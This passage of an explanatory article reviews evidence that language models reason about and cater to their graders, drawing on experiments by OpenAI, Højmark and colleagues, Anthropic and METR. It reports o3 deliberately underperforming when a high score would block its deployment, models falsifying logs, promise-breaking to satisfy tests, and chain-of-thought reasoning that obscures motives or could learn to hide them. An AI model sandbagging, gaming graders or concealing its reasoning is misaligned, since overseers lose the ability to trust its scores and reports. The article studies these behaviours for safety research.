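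The gap also measures something weaker than the motive Turner doubted, which would put reward ahead of the task itself. Using a grader's favourite quotation marks does not harm the task, and a model that breaks its promise does so to complete the work. Apart from isolated examples such as the even number, these experiments never made a model choose between the task and the reward. They also don't show why a model wants to please its grader. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that a schemer that pleased its grader to protect some later goal would have the same gap.

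The evidence of growth during training is also limited to one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The researchers had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so if a new model showed no gap, one couldn't tell whether it was indifferent to graders or had not learned what the documents said. In more complex tasks, the models often failed to recall what they had learned from the documents.

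Redwood Research describes the misbehaviour of current models as "somewhat incoherent", though it thinks the behaviour increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. It also mentions more mundane explanations for work that looks better than it is. Models get little training feedback on qualities that are hard to check, so they may lack the skill to achieve those qualities even when they try. A length penalty can also teach them to be less thorough.

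### When a model has no reason to expect a grader

OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the situation described to it. This seems to be rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with its coding agent, Codex, and in about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns in a sample from ChatGPT.

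OpenAI found the same contrast in GPT-5.6 Sol. It had the model write the next reply in real conversations with an earlier model. Metagaming was extremely rare in these simulations but much more common in some evaluations, particularly those with impossible coding tasks. This result is equally consistent with a habit specific to test-like situations and with a reward-seeker that thinks about graders only when it suspects there is one. It also means that observing everyday use can't establish how a model behaves when it believes it is being scored.

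A pair of evaluations of o3 is more informative because the cues were nearly identical. In both, OpenAI told the model that it was being evaluated, but in one a score above a threshold would block its deployment, and in the other a score below that threshold would. As training progressed, the model's reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly only in the version where a high score would block deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. If the word "evaluation" had merely triggered a habit, the increase should have appeared in both.

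Deployment was at stake there, so the result may reflect an interest in influence as much as in reward. The version of o3 that OpenAI released deliberately underperformed in 10.8 per cent of the samples, compared with 1.7 per cent before safety training. The researchers think the model did so at least partly because of the consequences for its deployment or abilities. A model that cared only about its score would have had no reason to lower it, unless it believed the real grader rewarded something else.

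### How far to trust stated reasoning

Much of this evidence comes from the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. If a model writes that it will break a promise because the grader only runs the tests, that is a clue to its motive. But the reasoning can be confused. The late checkpoint of o3 used "training" and "evaluation" almost interchangeably, and it gave words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" private meanings that reviewers had trouble spotting. OpenAI concluded that one can't simply read the reason for o3's misaligned actions from its chain of thought.

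Models also act on beliefs about graders that they don't write down. In tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two checkpoints of o3 reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. They also cite two results from Anthropic. A monitor that reads the internal activations of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. That experiment is stronger evidence than any transcript because it shows that the representation affected what the model did, but it doesn't show that the model valued reward for its own sake.

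A decline in a model's stated reasoning about graders is even harder to interpret than the presence of such reasoning. The table compares o3 at the end of its capabilities training with the version OpenAI released after safety training.

| Evaluation | Reasoning about graders or oversight, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1 per cent | 58.3 per cent |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9 per cent | 2.7 per cent |

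On the second evaluation, misaligned actions also fell, from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have learned either to act well for good reasons or not to mention the grader, and OpenAI says it can't yet tell which.

Models may also be getting slightly better at controlling what they write. When researchers asked for a particular style of reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 1.3 per cent of cases with about 5,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 0.4 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. That is still very little control. METR takes some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, and credits OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought, which might have taught the model to conceal its intentions. If future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, METR could become more worried, because they might have learned to evade detection. (OpenAI had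 the right to review METR's report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

The test with opposing beliefs could help here, since it doesn't depend on what a model writes. If safety training changed o3's motives, the released model should falsify fewer logs and be less influenced by what the grader rewards. If safety training only taught o3 what this particular grader rewards, changing that belief should bring much of the falsification back. Højmark and colleagues tested o3 only at checkpoints without safety training, so their results don't show which happened. They also doubt that the method will keep working on more capable models, which might detect that someone had implanted a belief and hide how they would otherwise have acted on it.
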